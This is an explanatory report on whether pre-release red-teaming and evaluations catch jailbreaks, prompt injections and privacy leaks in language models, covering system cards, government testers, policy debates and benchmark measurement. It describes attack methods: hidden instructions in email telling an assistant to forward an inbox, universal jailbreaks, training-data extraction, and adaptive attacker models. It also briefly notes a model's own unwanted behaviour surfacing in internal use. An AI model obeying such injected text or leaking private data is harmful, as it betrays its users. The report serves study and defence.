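# Can security tests before release catch privacy and robustness failures in new language models?

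## What can fail in a newly released model, and who tests for it

A large language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. A model that uses tools, such as a browser or an email account, to carry out tasks is called an agent. Before a company releases a new model, it checks whether people can make the model break its rules or give away private data, and outside testers sometimes check as well. Whether these checks catch failures in time is harder to answer than it looks, partly because "the model" and "in time" can each mean several things.

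### From training to release

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) splits the life of a model into four phases. In the first, pre-training, the model learns basic language from a huge dataset. In the second, the developer fine-tunes it on chosen examples so that it follows instructions, and in the third, adjusts it using people's judgments of its answers. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, belongs to these later training phases. The last phase is deployment, when the model goes into applications such as chatbots, email programs and code review.

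Personal information enters a model through its training data. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, the training data for GPT-5.2 came from the public internet, third parties, users, human trainers and researchers. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards.) Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model* that developers cannot audit all the text in collections this large, so they are bound to contain some private data.

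Training produces a set of weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that make up the model. Companies usually add safeguards, which are measures to stop harmful output. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the usual layers: training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and tracking use after release. A company can therefore release the same weights under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos.

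How people reach the model matters as much as what surrounds it. With most of the leading models, customers send text to the company's servers and get text back, while the weights stay on those servers. The company can therefore add a filter or withdraw the model after release. For example, after someone found a jailbreak technique serious enough to prompt US export controls, Anthropic's Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier, a program that flags forbidden requests. The classifier blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

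Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer has no such second chance. Whoever has a copy can run it without the filters and can retrain it until it stops refusing. *Beyond the binary*, a CFG report on how to govern such models, says that once released, "they cannot be contained". A downloaded copy also gives an attacker more access than a server does. Wang and colleagues call the downloader a white-box attacker, who can inspect everything except the training data, and the customer of a server a black-box attacker, who can only try inputs and look at the results. Verma and colleagues similarly sort attacks by the access each one needs: the model's input, material placed where the model will read it, its internal activations, or its weights and training data. Keeping a model on a server prevents most attacks of the last two kinds, but an outsider can still plant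 text on the web in the hope that it ends up in training data.

Open-weight models are also close behind the leading closed models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured that gap at six to ten months.

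### Robustness failures and privacy failures

Robustness is how well a model keeps to its intended behaviour when someone is trying to make it fail. The best-known robustness failure is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a chatbot might refuse a swindler's request for a letter that imitates a bank, then write the letter when the swindler makes the request look innocent.

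Anthropic grades the severity of jailbreaks on four criteria: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond what they could already do, how many different tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. The criteria come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September predecessors of the 5.2 models. A technique that scores high on the second criterion is called a universal jailbreak, meaning a single reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though testers set the exact threshold differently.

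In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. An attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. A typical target is an assistant that sorts a person's email. One message contains an instruction, perhaps invisible to a human reader, to forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger. When the model is an agent, people also call this agent hijacking.

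Neither failure is unusual. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that prompt injections succeed less often than they used to. It also says that sophisticated attackers have about a fifty per cent chance of getting past safeguards if they have ten attempts.

Privacy failures come from three places. The first is the model's weights. Models memorise passages of training data, meaning they store them in a form that lets them reproduce the text. Getting a model to output such a passage is called extraction. Wang and colleagues cite the classic demonstration, in which Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to produce email addresses and phone numbers. In the same way, a chatbot could give a stranger someone's mobile number because it once appeared on a club's web page. A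 subtler attack, membership inference, only estimates whether a given text was in the training data. This can still expose private information. For example, if the data came from patients with one illness, knowing that a person's record was in it reveals their diagnosis.

Private data can also be stored outside the model's weights, in whatever an agent has permission to read. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "always-on agents", each with its own computer, that work across the apps a user chooses to connect. Even if such an agent never saw the user's calendar in training, it could open the calendar and copy a medical appointment into a message to a colleague. Company chatbots that look up documents before they answer pose a similar risk. Wang and colleagues warn that users can word their questions to draw out material that the documents' owner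 meant to keep private.

Failures can also occur in the service around the model, which includes accounts, logs, stored conversations, and the software that carries text back and forth. A fault in that software could show one customer's chat history to another, and no amount of prompting the model would reveal it.

Privacy and robustness failures overlap. In the hijacked email assistant, a robustness failure causes a privacy failure, and a team that tests only for harmful answers could miss it. A model may reveal memorised data even without a clever attack.

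### Bare model, safeguarded model, finished product

A test result means little unless the reader knows what the testers examined. They may have tested the bare model (the weights without any filters or monitoring), the model with its safeguards on, or the finished product that customers use, with its standing instructions, connected tools and stored data.

Anthropic's September card has results for all of these, and they can differ greatly. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials against the JavaScript engine of an older version of Firefox, though it was given known crashes to start from and some of the browser's defences were left out. Fable 5.1 has identical weights, but on most interfaces, when its classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it instead. Because the classifiers fired consistently on these cyber tests, Anthropic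 concluded that the public product is no more useful for such work than Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 also gave undesirable answers to single, ordinary harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but the standing instructions on the claude.ai website improved its results.

Tests should cover the model itself as well as the finished product. In the autumn of 2026 the nonprofit SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release, in several configurations. One benchmark consisted of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With all production safeguards on, the model refused every time. With the biology classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, where earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. The classifiers had hidden a gap in the model's own training, which a test of the finished product alone would have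 missed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) explains that such gaps matter because attackers may get past the classifiers, and developers may switch them off for trusted customers. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

Descriptions of a model's safeguards can be inconsistent, even within a single document. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 both as having "more permissive safeguards" and as having none. Part of the problem is that refusal training changes the model's weights, so a model without added safeguards normally still refuses some requests. For some tests, developers make a version without refusal training, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only" and SecureBio calls "railfree". Testing these versions helps show how much harm a model could do if every defence failed, but not how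 hard the defences are to beat. The UK's AISI warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the models were tested with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe the models as the public uses them.

### Who tests, and when

Developers do most of the testing before release. Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on prompt injection and on jailbreaks, both from a fixed set and over several turns of conversation. Some of this work is routine measurement and some is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Verma and colleagues compare ordinary evaluation to running existing software tests, and red-teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. One of Anthropic's in-house tests uses an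 adaptive attack, meaning one that adjusts to the defence it meets. A model without safeguards attacks the safeguarded one, with up to 400 calls, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation when an approach fails.

Developers also hire red teams. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic contracted outside firms, including Trajectory Labs, which spent roughly 74 hours testing, and 10a Labs, which ran more than 6,700 prompts. Another firm, Gray Swan, used its own automated attacker.

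Two government bodies do much of the remaining testing before release. UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, its director writes in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Its red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI also tests models after release, and developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

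None of this access is guaranteed. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (eWeek) notes that the institute can still find problems after release, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from Britain until American authorities had tested them, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The White House had dropped the request by mid-October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

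Academics, nonprofits, security firms and bug-bounty researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, mostly start testing after release because they usually get access to the model on launch day, the same way customers do. Exceptions include SecureBio and a live bug bounty on prompt injection that Anthropic lists in a system card from June 2026. Testing after release has advantages, because outside testers far outnumber insiders, have no launch date to meet, and attack what people actually use.

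Security firms commonly sell filters, monitoring or testing services, so they gain when their published attacks succeed often. Developers have the opposite incentive, since they sell the model. These incentives don't justify dismissing either side's numbers, but they are a reason to check whether each side tested the model alone or with its filters. A firm can report a high attack success rate by attacking a bare model that no customer will use, and a developer can report a low one by testing the model behind a filter.

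### Three meanings of "in time"

In the strictest sense, testers catch a failure only if they find it before the model's public release. The missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra meet this definition. SecureBio got access to the model on October 26, sent preliminary findings on October 30, and received updated versions on November 6. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

A looser meaning is *before harmful use*, when the public may already have the model but nobody has yet used the flaw to hurt anyone. This is arguably the meaning that matters most to the people at risk, and it is also the hardest to establish. A company can search the traffic on its own servers for signs of abuse, though it may miss some, but nobody can search the traffic of a model that runs on a stranger's computer.

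The last standard is *before the release becomes irreversible*. For a model on a company's servers, that point may never come, so Anthropic could still repair Fable 5 after release. That repair was too late by the first standard but in time by this one. By the standard of harmful use, it depends on what people did with the jailbreak before the repair. An open-weight model's release is irreversible immediately, so a flaw that testers miss beforehand stays in every copy already downloaded.

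Privacy complicates this a little. A company can stop its chatbot from reciting a phone number, but people who have already read the number will still know it. Catching a leak *before harmful use* therefore means catching it before anyone reads the data, which leaves much less time than the phrase suggests.

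## Three views of what testing before release can achieve

SecureBio caught the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. People who build and study these models disagree about how far to generalise from such cases. Some want a model's release to depend on thorough independent tests. Others hold that no test can certify a model as robust, because attackers adapt and the harm depends on where people use the model. Still others think that releasing a model in stages, monitoring its use and repairing it quickly protects the public better than one round of tests.

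Part of the disagreement is about what it means to catch a failure "in time". People who want to use tests to decide whether a model can be released mean before release. Defenders of staged release accept catching a flaw while it has done little harm and can still be repaired. Sceptics about certification often focus on safeguards outside the model. For example, a mail filter can prevent harm by blocking a fraudulent email, even if a model wrote it on request and no tester had flagged the problem.

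### Tests as a gate

The case for making release depend on security tests starts from the claim that models usually fall to attacks that developers already know how to stop. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, attacked four leading models and could jailbreak two of them cheaply. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack and that a defence already exists for each. Other developers run those defences in their own products. FAR.AI concludes that developers' choices, rather than the limits of technology, now determine how secure a model is.

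FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the results. The standard sets out the attacks that a leading model should withstand, and it is built entirely from defences that at least some developers have already deployed. A developer that falls short can't call a requirement impossible, because a competitor already meets it.

FAR.AI also argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try another, so the danger to the public depends heavily on the safeguards of the least protected advanced model available. A careful developer can do little about that by improving its own safeguards, which is a reason to want a common standard.

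Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues that companies shouldn't be the ones to decide whether their own models meet the bar. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, to campaign for independent audits, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest version of the argument. A company that judges its own model too risky to release loses money by saying so, which pressures its safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. Close-knit teams also talk themselves out of their doubts. A careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, and customers can't tell the two apart. As evidence that outsiders help, Brundage and colleagues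 point to the British and American government testers, who have found problems that developers then fixed before release.

The companies' record partly supports this distrust. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, all three top developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises within the past two years, with no outside standard to stop them.

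The common failures are known and fixable, one badly defended model endangers everybody, and companies have reasons to judge their own models leniently. Together, these points make a reasonable argument for having an outsider test every leading model against a common standard and delaying the release of any that fail.

Few advocates state that last step so flatly. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its standard when they buy AI and use it to decide where to spend limited testing budgets. Brundage and colleagues list eight principles for audits, which don't include a power to block a release. AVERI hopes that business customers and insurers will demand audits if governments don't make them compulsory, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

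Anthropic's chief executive comes closer to asking for tests that can block a release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the danger of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. He adds that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks, so a compulsory minimum standard would probably burden Anthropic less than some of its rivals.

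The United States has already had something like a release gate, though without an agreed standard. In June 2026 the federal government in effect curbed the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this a de facto licensing scheme and adds that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

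FAR.AI made its attacks by taking existing jailbreaks apart and having software recombine the pieces, so it was unlikely to find weaknesses outside the known classes. The result is good evidence that known attacks still work on some models, but weak evidence that most failures come from known attacks rather than ones nobody has thought of yet. It also concerns jailbreaks for chemical, biological and cyber attacks. FAR.AI wasn't looking for memorised phone numbers or emails leaked from inboxes, so extending the claim to privacy would need separate evidence.

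FAR.AI warns that meeting its bar does not certify a model as secure. One successful attack proves a weakness, but however many attacks fail, another might succeed. A test can therefore justify holding a model back, but it can't establish that releasing the model is safe. There is still an argument for requiring models to pass tests before release, though it is more modest than the claim that "tests should decide".

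The practical difficulties may be worse. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models. Good tests also become less useful over time. One expert in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) says that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it.

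Replacing a worn-out test can be expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the company, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices.

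Advocates of audits know that their tools are immature. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best current practice. At the next level, the auditor sees more confidential information and examines the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. An auditor at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. If a government began requiring models to pass an audit before release tomorrow, it would mostly have to rely on audits at the lowest level.

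Their proposal also concentrates on closed models. Only part of it applies to open-weight models, where a gate would matter most.

### Why no test can certify a model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this effort wrongly focuses on the model itself. They explained why in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails people a link to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harmful part is the linked page, which the model writing the email has no access to. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, including the many harmless ones.

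They find the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is general biology, so a model guaranteed never to help one would have to refuse to help all bioengineers. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

The examples rest on two premises. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside the conversation, and an attacker can keep those facts from the model. If both are true, no training can make a model refuse all harmful requests and only those, and no test can show that it does. Narayanan and Kapoor say that when people ask whether a model can be misused, "the answer is always yes". They would put most defences where attacks land, for example by using email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses against phishing. They would have red teams work out what each new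 model enables attackers to do, so that defenders get an early warning.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on jailbreaks being impossible to fix. They call jailbreaks "potentially fixable", and the misuse that worries them needs no jailbreak. They also make exceptions for outputs that are bad whatever anyone does with them, including memorised copyrighted text, and think it makes sense to work on the model itself in those cases. Memorised private data looks like a similar case, since a model that recites a stranger's home address to a user has already done the damage. Context still matters a little, because a shop's phone number and a private person's look much alike, but a tester can at least find out whether the model outputs the number. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to prompt injection than to misuse.

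The point about attackers adapting comes from *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the experience of Microsoft's red team. The team had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. The paper cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing a certain output, however small, some sufficiently long prompt will draw that output from it. Training a model to refuse reduces the probability of harmful outputs without bringing it to zero, so jailbreaks get harder but remain possible.

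The result guarantees only that such a prompt exists. It doesn't show how to find one or what the search would cost, and it doesn't account for filters that might block the model's answer. The Microsoft team focuses on cost, adopting an aim from ordinary computer security, which is to make an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain. In early 2025 they judged that jailbreaking most models was still cheap, which would explain why real attackers seldom used expensive methods.

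To make attacks harder, they recommend several rounds of attack and repair before release, the approach Microsoft took with its Phi-3 models. They write that the work "will never be complete", but they hope that prompt injection will be largely contained, as buffer overflows have been. These memory bugs were a widespread problem in software in the early 2000s, and better design and layered defences have since largely contained them.

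Microsoft's experience also supports the point that risk depends on the setting. The same model can help write stories or summarise patients' records, and mistakes in the summaries matter much more. The red team found that an outdated piece of ordinary software in a video-processing application could have let an attacker reach internal systems. A test of the language model alone would have missed this flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that designers should assume any model that reads untrusted material may output anything, including any private information in its input.

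They are also wary of standard benchmarks, which cover only harms that someone has already defined. When newer models seemed more persuasive than older ones, the team had to devise its own test, in which it connected a jailbroken model to speech software to see whether the combination could run voice scams. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) had already surveyed how companies and researchers do red-teaming and found little agreement on what it involves. They warn in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

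The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is Cullen O'Keefe's *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). O'Keefe accepts a number of their points but argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting around it, so blanket statements either way don't help. The GPT-6.2 Astra case is a good example of a measure that belongs in the model. SecureBio found a definite gap in the model's own refusals, and OpenAI closed it. This didn't certify that the model was safe, but the test was still useful, just as brake tests help keep cars with failing brakes off the road even though cars that pass can still crash.

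Developers can also supply some of the context that a model lacks. Anthropic requires organisations to apply for access to Mythos, which leaves less uncertainty about who is using the model. Models also now carry out more of an attack themselves than they did in early 2024. Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes into working browser exploits in most of its trials, which is a much larger part of an attack than writing a phishing email. This strengthens the case for testing the model, although a defender may want the same exploit to check a repair.

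Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main argument and broadened it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that testers can't anticipate all the conditions a system will meet in use, citing a sepsis-prediction tool sold by the health-records company Epic. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for "a broad portfolio of defenses", in which making models behave well is one part and society's resilience is the most neglected part. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend on every developer getting its safeguards right.

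Resilience has drawbacks, as the 2024 essay acknowledges. Defences outside the model burden everyone else, for example when people have to stop treating a realistic video as evidence. Some harms also have no defence comparable to spam filters, which email companies have spent two decades working on. A society facing a new engineered pathogen would have much less to protect it.

### Releasing in stages and repairing quickly

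OpenAI at first held back GPT-2 because it feared malicious use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company then expected human-level AI to arrive in a single jump, and thought it could prepare only by treating early systems with more caution than they seemed to need. It now expects a long series of increasingly useful systems, each with lessons for the next. It calls the resulting policy of learning from release "iterative deployment", and writes that on this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

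The argument holds only if progress is gradual enough for lessons from one model to apply to the next. Real users must also reveal problems that testers miss, and those problems must be small enough when they first appear for the company to fix them and for everyone else to recover. Under these conditions, a company learns more by releasing a model carefully and monitoring it than by keeping it in the laboratory for another six months. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, adds that society needs time with each level of capability to adapt to it.

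Monitoring can draw on more evidence than testing, an advantage Narayanan and Kapoor also noticed. A filter has to classify a request as it arrives, often with little information. Someone who reviews an account afterwards may have hundreds of requests to look at, and sometimes an actual attack to compare them with, which makes misuse easier to recognise.

Support for this approach also comes from outside the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* examines an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before staff could use the model widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Long tasks across many connected systems were hard to reproduce in a short test. The institute concludes that evaluation before deployment "remains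 necessary" but shouldn't be the main focus. It would put more emphasis on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling, and repeated decisions about whether a system may keep running.

The Mythos Preview case is about a model's own unwanted behaviour, so it is only indirectly relevant to jailbreaks and leaks. It shows that a "stage" can come before public release. Anthropic's employees used the model first, and a problem found during their use can still count as caught in time by the strictest standard.

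OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on its joint work with American and British government testers, concludes that ongoing collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value" than one-off evaluations before deployment. This remark is similarly ambiguous, because some of the joint work took place before the products were released and some afterwards. It therefore supports testing repeatedly more than it supports testing after release.

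When developers learn about flaws by releasing a model, somebody has to run into each flaw first. This may be acceptable for a jailbreak that produces something mildly embarrassing, but a privacy leak is more serious, since the first person to run into it may be reading someone else's medical records. Altman now calls the worry about releasing GPT-2's weights "misplaced", and he may be right about misuse. But Carlini and colleagues extracted email addresses and phone numbers from GPT-2, and OpenAI could not remove them from copies that people had already downloaded.

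A more serious objection is that progress may not be gradual. If a dangerous ability arrives in a single release, developers could first learn of it through a disaster in real use. OpenAI partly concedes this, describing what it learns from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones and saying that some future systems may be too risky for ordinary release. It might then limit them to trusted users or secure settings, or release only their outputs. Before sharing weights, it would consider how a malicious user could retrain the model.

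Critics also question who decides the pace of release. Under iterative deployment, the company that sells access to a model usually judges whether one stage went well enough to begin the next, and that company gains from arguments for release. Leading developers' record on their own commitments makes it hard to rely on that judgment without some outside check.

### Where the views are compatible

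Most of these people agree with each other more than the titles of their work suggest. According to the summary of *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), Brundage wants audits of whole companies as well as models. Brundage and colleagues write that an accurate finding can become misleading "within days or weeks" as a company changes its model or the software around it. They propose continuous automated monitoring, with a fresh review after each major release or serious incident. Advocates of staged release ask for much of this too, but Brundage and colleagues want an outsider to do the checking.

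OpenAI is the best-known defender of learning by release, but it also wants outside tests. In a post on external testing, OpenAI says that third-party assessors protect it against "self-confirmation" and help it decide what to deploy. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives independent evaluations a "critical role". Altman adds that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy, and he expects periods when developers and governments will have to solve serious problems before going further.

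Narayanan and Kapoor want third parties to lead red-teaming, for a reason close to Brundage's. A developer has an incentive not to build the strongest possible attack, because it may discover a use of its model that it can't prevent and would then have to admit releasing the model anyway. They also caution that the funders of outside testers may have interests of their own.

FAR.AI and Microsoft's red team both judge security by what an attack costs, though they seem at first to disagree. FAR.AI estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak, and the Microsoft team wants to raise that cost above the value of the attack. Neither expects an unbreakable model, and nor does Amodei, who writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", in a passage that Stanton (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

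Some people have put their names to more than one of these positions. Rishi Bommasani, who wrote the 2026 statement on resilience with Kapoor and Narayanan, also wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with O'Keefe and 46 others. According to the paper, its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it, but Bommasani and O'Keefe evidently saw no contradiction in contributing.

So a government or company could combine the three views without contradiction. It could block the release of models that fail against known attacks, monitor the ones that pass, and strengthen defences elsewhere against whatever gets through. According to Axios, some evaluators want outside testing to begin while a model is still in training, which would make the choice between testing early and testing late less stark.

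The views conflict again when time or money is short. If testers find a flaw the day before a launch, someone who believes in fast repair is more likely to go ahead than to postpone. A fixed budget can pay for either another month of red-teaming or a larger team to watch live traffic. Developers of open-weight models can neither monitor nor repair downloaded copies, which leaves only tests before release and defences outside the model.

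How to strike the balance depends largely on matters of fact, and six questions divide the views most sharply:

1. How often do new models still fail against attacks that were already public when they came out?
2. After long and skilled testing, how often do attackers still find a new method that works?
3. Can testers find out before release what private data a model has memorised?
4. How many leaks come from the products and agents built on a model, where a test of the model alone would miss them?
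5. Do testers get enough time and access to find the flaws that they would be able to find?
6. When a flaw comes to light after release, can the developer repair it before it harms anyone?

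## How resistance to attack is measured, and what a pass proves

Answers to most of these questions rely on one number, the attack success rate. It is either the share of attack attempts that work or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt works. If a tester tries 50 wordings of each of 100 harmful requests, and exactly one wording of each request works, the success rate is 2% when counting attempts and 100% when counting requests.

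Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that jailbreak studies often don't make clear how they calculated attack success rates. They argue that two rates can be compared only if both estimate the same quantity and both measure it accurately. Published rates often fail to meet one of these conditions.

### Fixed sets of harmful requests

The cheapest test sends a model a list of plainly worded harmful requests and measures the share it fulfils. HarmBench, a widely used collection, has 400 of them. A program usually judges the replies, either by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or by having another language model read them. Anyone can repeat the test on the next version of the model, which helps show whether a safeguard has stopped working.

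Attackers rarely ask so plainly, though. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026), an independent researcher, sent twelve models 400 plain harmful requests each, then sent the same requests wrapped in published jailbreak templates. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fulfilled 1.8% of the plain requests and 9.4% of the wrapped ones. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the figures were 11.8% and 70.8%. The models ranked in almost the same order both times, so a plain test can give a rough ranking, but it understated the risk for every model. Even with 400 requests, chance alone can move a rate near 50% by about five points either way, so small gaps between models mean little.

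The lists of test requests can be poor. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large published evaluation and found questions about how to use adult dating apps and how adult websites charge their subscribers. They judged that only one of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did so. A model that answers such questions looks unsafe in the results, even though answering them is reasonable.

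Public lists can also make a model look too safe, if its developer has trained it on the exact requests.

### Replaying known jailbreaks

A tougher test disguises harmful requests with jailbreak methods that people have already published or reported. Testers can draw on research papers or collections such as the one kept by 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI. The benchmarking consortium MLCommons runs a test of this kind, which Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*.

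The benchmark uses a paired design. MLCommons chose 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and sent them unaltered to eight open-weight models. It then disguised the same requests with known jailbreaks and sent them again under the same settings. An automated judge marked every reply as safe or unsafe. The main result is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe replies without an attack − share of safe replies under attack

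Across all the models, 88.92% of replies were safe without an attack and 81.35% were safe under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

Pairing results with and without an attack separates the effect of the attack from bad behaviour that was there already. Under attack, the models gave unsafe replies to about 17% of requests about violent crime and 16% of those about suicide and self-harm. Without an attack, the figures were 1.56% and 14.06%, so the jailbreaks caused nearly all the unsafe replies in the first category but very few in the second. A small gap between the two results doesn't show that a model is safe, because the model may already answer harmful requests when asked plainly. For privacy, the gap was only 2.89 points, but the models had failed on 17.71% of the undisguised requests.

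Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they behaved better under attack. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their replies. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which. They also point out that a developer could shrink a model's gap by training it to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests.

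MLCommons chose the 264 requests because, in a trial run, each had drawn unsafe replies from at least two of twelve models but safe replies from most of the others, so the attacks would have some refusals to overcome. Because the requests aren't a random sample of what people ask, the overall rates are weak evidence of how often these models give unsafe replies in ordinary use. The benchmark also covers only single text messages and excludes agents, longer conversations and closed models.

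MLCommons keeps its selection of attacks secret so that developers can't train against it, but by design the test includes only attacks that somebody already knew about.

### When a program does the judging

MLCommons checked its judge, which combines several language models, against 859 replies labelled by people. The judge passed 16.4% of the harmful replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe replies as harmful. Its designers had tuned it to let few harmful replies through, even if that meant more false alarms. Maple and colleagues say the errors are still well above their target.

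A judge with a 37.9% false-alarm rate would flag about that share of replies as unsafe even if every reply were safe, yet the benchmark's overall unsafe rate under attack was 18.65%. The labelled replies must therefore have been much harder to judge than the benchmark's typical reply, perhaps because fewer of them were plain refusals. If so, nobody can use the two error rates to correct the published results.

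Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula for how a judge's errors distort a success rate:

measured rate = (h × t) + (f × (1 − t))

Here *t* is the true success rate, *h* is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates can still be 60% and 46%, if *h* is 90% and *f* is 30% on the first model, while *h* is 76% and *f* is 16% on the second. The second model seems safer only because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on its replies.

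*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) presents the most pessimistic evidence on judges. It compares the verdicts of four well-known automated judges with human labels collected for 6,642 replies, which four open-weight models gave under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Taking a vote among them didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

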